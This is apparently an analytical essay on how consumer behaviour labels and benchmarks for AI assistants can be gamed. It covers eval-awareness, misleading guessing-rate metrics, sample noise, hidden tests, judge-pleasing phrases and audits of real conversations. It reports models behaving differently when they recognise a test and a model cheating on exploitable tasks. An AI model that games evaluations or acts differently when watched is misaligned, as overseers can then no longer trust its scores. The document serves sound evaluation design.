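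A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and any change can go in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

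A behaviour label is vulnerable to gaming because its criteria are public and its simulated users repeatedly apply the same kind of pressure. A model could easily guess that a lonely teenager who keeps asking it to stay is part of a test on dependence.

One precaution is to run some conversations twice, with and without a hint about the test's purpose, and publish the difference. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) similarly argues that developers should report how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. A large difference would show that a score is unreliable, but a small one would be weaker evidence that it is reliable, since the model may have guessed the purpose without the hint.

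### A measure that rewards silence

A single number can mislead even if every conversation is genuine. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on thousands of difficult factual questions and tells them to answer only when confident. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, so "guessing rate" is a clearer name.

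Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines 16. Its guessing rate is the 24 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 60%. Only 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, are false, though a reader might take the guessing rate to mean that 60% are. The next table compares this assistant with three other invented ones.

| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Right minus wrong |
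|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| Declines more | 50 | 14 | 36 | 28% | 36 |
| Declines almost everything | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 4 |
| Knows more | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 82 |

The second assistant has half the original's guessing rate, although it gives ten fewer correct answers. The third has the best rate but is nearly useless. The fourth makes a third as many mistakes as the original but has the worst rate, because it guesses at most of the few questions it can't answer.

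Something like the third case has already happened. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. A model of that size can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the others.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This penalises wrong guesses, but a model that declines every question scores zero, which can still rank well if most other models score below zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *AA-Omniscience* that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. That is no longer true now that the best models score around 50. The net score is also the same for the first two assistants in the table, although someone checking drug doses might prefer the second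 and a quiz writer the first.

Declining more questions can be a real improvement. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models from Meta and Google each gave a correct description in 38.8% of cases, but Meta's invented an answer in 30% and Google's in 58.7%, because Meta's declined more often. Several other models declined about half the questions, which *KGHaluBench* considers too many. A score based only on correct answers instead encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains.

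The simplest protection is to print all three counts, such as "Out of 100 hard questions, 60 right, 24 wrong, 16 declined." A developer could still make its assistant decline more often, but readers would see any resulting drop in correct answers.

Other behaviours need a partner measure too. An assistant that never changes its answer would get 100% on the invented flattery test, which counts how often it keeps to a correct answer under pressure. The label should also report whether the assistant accepts a correction when the user is right. Adding a partner roughly doubles the number of test conversations and gives readers one more figure, so it makes sense to pair only those measures on which an assistant could score well by following a crude rule.

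### What six conversations can show

ImpactBench tests each metric in six conversations per model. If a model would pass half of such conversations in the long run, its measured pass rate would typically differ from 50% by about 20 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 6)). Two identical models with that true rate would differ by at least two passes out of six in 39% of comparisons.

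This much noise makes the measure easy to game. A developer that tested 27 identical copies of this model would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that passed five or more of its six conversations.

The six conversations aren't fully independent either, because each situation appears twice, once with a teenager and once with an adult. A model that fails with the adult may well fail with the teenager for the same reason. The table gives the standard error at a 50% pass rate under two extreme assumptions, and the true value is somewhere between the two.

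| Metrics combined | Conversations | All conversations independent | All six on each metric end alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20 points | 50 points |
| 10 | 60 | 6 points | 16 points |
| 50 | 300 | 3 points | 7 points |
| 349 (all harmful behaviours) | 2,094 | 1 point | 3 points |

A single metric therefore can't support a grade, but a total over many metrics can. The 39-point gap between the best and worst models on avoiding harm is far too large to be chance, but the 2-point gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.6 could easily be chance. When MIT Media Lab recalculated the results 10,000 times with randomly drawn data, broad groups of models stayed the same, while some neighbours in the ranking changed places.

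ImpactBench would need 100 independent conversations per metric, or 80,900 per model instead of 4,854, to bring the standard error of each metric down to 5 points. It would be more sensible to grade only the totals and treat individual metrics as clues about what to test next. Large samples don't correct for poorly chosen questions, though. Jackson and colleagues found that scores on their 6,000 questions barely changed over ten repetitions, which shows that the models answered consistently, but any fault in the choice of questions would affect all ten repetitions.

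Developers can gain more from random variation in scores when the results are reported as letter grades, because a few points can change the grade. Only two points separated Luna's B- from Sonnet's C+. A developer just below a cut-off has good reason to retake the test, or to make a small change aimed at it, as Chile's cereal makers did with their recipes.

A continuous score with a margin, such as "71, give or take 4", removes the cut-off and costs almost nothing to print, but people in a hurry understand letters more easily. A label could keep the letters and print "B or C" when the margin crosses a cut-off. Luna and Sonnet would then probably have the same overall grade.

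### Hidden tests and public scrutiny

A held-out test uses questions the developer hasn't seen. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. When it compared 86 models in October 2026, the scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points, so training on the public questions hadn't noticeably inflated the scores. The comparison can also expose gaming, since a model that scores much higher on the public questions was probably trained on them.

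ImpactBench could do the same by writing a hidden counterpart for each of its public situations. OpenAI describes tests written privately by experts as resource-intensive, but an AI model can draft conversations cheaply. Experts would still have to check the drafts. Those who reviewed a sample of ImpactBench's existing situations considered 75.9% of them good or very good tests of the metric.

The harder problem is keeping the test secret. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that runs its own model can collect every question the ranking sends to it. The developer of a graded assistant would likewise receive the test conversations the first time anyone used them. A contract could forbid the company to keep them, but writing new conversations for each round is safer.

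Rotating tests in this way makes scores harder to compare over time. After Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models scored lower, although the models hadn't changed. A label's owner would have to rerun some older assistants on every new set of questions to tell whether a lower score came from a harder test or a worse assistant.

Rotation also doesn't prevent developers from learning which answers the judge favours. Visitors to Arena bring new questions every day, yet Meta could still tailor a model to their taste. A developer might discover that certain phrases earn a pass from an AI judge in almost any conversation. Using several judges from different companies, with people checking a random sample of verdicts, would make such tricks less reliable.

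A strong argument against too much secrecy is that outsiders can't find faults in a test they can't read. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could compare each task description with its tests and the original repair. Such access matters even more for tests of behaviour, because ImpactBench's outside experts often disagreed about what should count as a pass. A developer whose assistant gets an F for learning should be able to show that the judge misread a conversation, and a parent should be able to see what the F means.

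Delaying publication of the test conversations would preserve most of the benefits of both publishing them and keeping them secret. The test's owner could publish the criteria and some examples from the start, then release all the conversations once a new set had replaced them. Independent reviewers could inspect the hidden set in the meantime. Some mistakes would be found only after people had relied on the grade, so the owner would have to publish corrections as prominently as the original result. For matters of degree such as flattery, a delay of a few months seems worth accepting to have a test that developers can't rehearse.

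### Testing what people actually use

The Llama 4 episode is a good reason to test the finished product. For a behaviour label, testers could open ordinary accounts and talk with the assistant through its app, so the score would cover everything the company adds to the model. This would also make it harder for the company to supply a special version for the test.

Such testing is slower than testing through the API because apps are built for people typing one message at a time. Companies may also forbid automated use or recognise the testers' accounts. The results would depend on settings and the assistant's memory, so testers would need both new accounts and accounts with a long history.

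A grade also goes out of date when the company updates the assistant. The owner could repeat a small part of the test every month, on dates the company doesn't know, and run the full test if the results changed. With 200 conversations before an update and 200 after, a 70% pass rate would have to change by about 9 percentage points before the difference clearly exceeded chance. Monthly checks would therefore catch a large deterioration but miss a gradual one unless the owner combined the results of several months.

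Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need far more access than this, the same as employees have, because testing only the final model misses problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator. For a consumer label, the product that reaches the user matters most, and testers can obtain that without special access. They would need the company's help only to examine real conversations.

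### Real conversations and real effects

An audit of real conversations avoids the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. The company could let an outside auditor run the judge on a random sample inside the company's systems and take away only the totals, so the auditor would not need to copy anyone's private messages. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use shows that a developer can at least do this kind of work itself.

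Rare behaviours would be hard to measure this way. If an assistant encourages isolation in one conversation out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no cases. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about ten to one. Somebody would have to read the flagged conversations, which are likely to be the most private ones.

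Comparisons between companies could also mislead. An assistant popular with lonely people will have more conversations about loneliness, so it could look worse than a rival that handles such conversations less well but rarely has them. New York's heart surgeons faced a similar problem with very ill patients, and adjusting for differences between users would be as imperfect as adjusting for differences between patients was. The company would also control the data, so the auditor would need a way to confirm that the sample was complete.

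Even a perfect audit of conversations wouldn't show whether users were better or worse off. A trial that randomly assigned people to assistants for several weeks could measure this directly. But the trial would need about 1,600 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of them. Companies might also replace the assistants before the results were ready.

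Such trials are therefore too slow and expensive for grading each new model, but an occasional one could show which metrics are worth keeping. If students learned no more from assistants with high pass rates on learning than from assistants with low ones, the label's owner should change the metric. The trials can't use satisfaction as the outcome, because people in several experiments were satisfied with assistants that flattered them. A test of what students can do without the assistant would be much harder to game.

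### Behaviours that aren't on the label

An easier way to detect a superficial fix is to test a related behaviour that doesn't count towards the grade. Suppose Birch's pass rate for keeping to a correct answer rises from 69% to 89% after an update, but its pass rate on the label owner's hidden test of whether it praises weak essays rises only from 66% to 68%. With 200 conversations for each figure, the 18-point difference between the two improvements has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Birch's developer has probably fixed the labelled behaviour without reducing flattery in general.

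*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that describes its results as very tentative, reports that an Anthropic model almost never cheated in most parts of a benchmark but did cheat on a separate task with exploitable flaws. The benchmark alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The model also cheated less when told that it was in a test of its behaviour.

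Comparing a labelled behaviour with a related one also has limits as a safeguard. A narrow fix may still help users, since an assistant that sticks to correct answers is better than one that doesn't, even if its feedback on essays hasn't improved. A gap between the two behaviours is weak evidence of gaming unless they moved together in earlier models. And once the label's owner publishes results for the related behaviour, developers will start to work on that one too, so the owner will have to keep finding new ones.

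### Which behaviours are easiest to game?

The rate at which an assistant invents facts is the best candidate for a durable measure. Factual questions have correct answers, so scores depend little on a judge's taste, and testers can easily write new ones. Refusals are easy to count, but the count is meaningless alone because an assistant can avoid all refusals by answering dangerous requests too. Testers can prevent this by pairing similar requests, one safe and one dangerous, and reporting both results.

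Privacy looks like a strength of current models. On ImpactBench, they passed 80.6% of tests for desirable privacy and security behaviour and avoided harmful behaviour in 72.8%. But a conversation shows only what the assistant writes, not what the company stores or shares, and Apple's unchecked labels are a reason not to rely on the company's own account of that.

Dependence is probably the hardest behaviour to measure in a way that survives gaming. In emotional conversations, models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests, and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. A developer could quickly filter out such phrases and score much better without making people any less reliant on the assistant. Dependence also develops over weeks, which a six-turn conversation can't capture.

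The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has yet tested how well these measures withstand gaming.

| Behaviour | Ease of gaming a single score | Ease with the best safeguards | Safeguards that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Easy | Hard | Right, wrong and declined answers shown together; new questions each round |
| Refusals | Very easy | Fairly hard | Matched safe and dangerous requests |
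| Flattery | Easy | Moderate | Cases in which the user is right; related behaviours kept off the label |
| Privacy | Easy | Moderate | Inspection of what data the company keeps and shares |
| Dependence | Very easy | Still fairly easy | Audits of real conversations; trials lasting several weeks |
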